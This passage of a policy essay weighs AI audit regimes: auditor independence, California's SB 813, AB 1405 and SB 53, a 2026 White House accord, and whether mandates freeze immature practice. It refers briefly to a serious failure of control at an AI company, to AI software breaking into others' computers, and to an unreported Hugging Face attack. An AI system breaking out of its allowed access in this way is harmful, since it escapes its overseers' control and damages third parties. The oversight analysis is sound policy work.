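A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit firm. Their most ambitious idea is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

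Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, insure them or might audit them, so they would benefit if audits became normal. The proposal may still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at its claim that the supply of auditors should grow "at a rapid pace without compromising quality". Those two aims usually conflict, particularly when the companies being audited can pay the same experts more than auditors can.

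On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered people may audit compliance with state law. Both laws address the quality of auditors, but as Xinhua describes them, neither requires a developer to hire one.

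The six signatories of the 2026 White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December and to keep meeting to develop industry standards. They will have auditors two years before California has a register, and no outside body has approved the standards those auditors will apply. The companies know best which controls fail, so their talks could produce something useful quickly. But if the talks lead to a permanent standards body, its independence will depend on details the accord leaves open, such as who appoints its members and whether it can publish findings that a company dislikes.

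### Do mandates freeze immature practice?

The main argument against writing all this into law is that nobody yet knows which practices work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's audit laws because national and international standards were still developing. Newsom made a related point in 2024 when he vetoed a stricter bill than SB 53, warning that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

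This side can already point to SB 53. Legislators wrote its 2025 definition of a critical safety incident with deaths and billion-dollar losses in mind, and within a year the most serious known failure of control at an AI company fell outside that definition.

But voluntary rules also go out of date. The US government's nonbinding guidance on DNA screening did not change from 2010 to 2023, and the IGSC's entry test also became outdated. This happens when no one has both the authority and a reason to revise the rules, and a legal mandate can at least make someone responsible for revising them.

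*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a large group of researchers with the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to act under uncertainty. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, the state checks their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which may lead some readers to discount its case for relying on companies, though the report discloses both moves.

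This approach is persuasive for the content of safety practices, where little is known, but it is a poor reason to delay duties that need no further research. A company can already report that its software has broken into someone else's computers, publish its test results on the day of release and tell the truth about whether it followed its policy. Competition is also least likely to make these duties too burdensome to keep.

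Competition is the best argument for going further. A Google DeepMind employee who had joined 1,133 other AI insiders in asking Washington for a way to slow the race told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. A law could impose the same pause on every company it covers, which Anthropic said it could not achieve alone. In September OpenAI urged Congress to set mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both support a comprehensive bill, Barmann noted in November, but Congress has not passed it, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from acting on their own.

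By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which let the Hugging Face attack go unreported.
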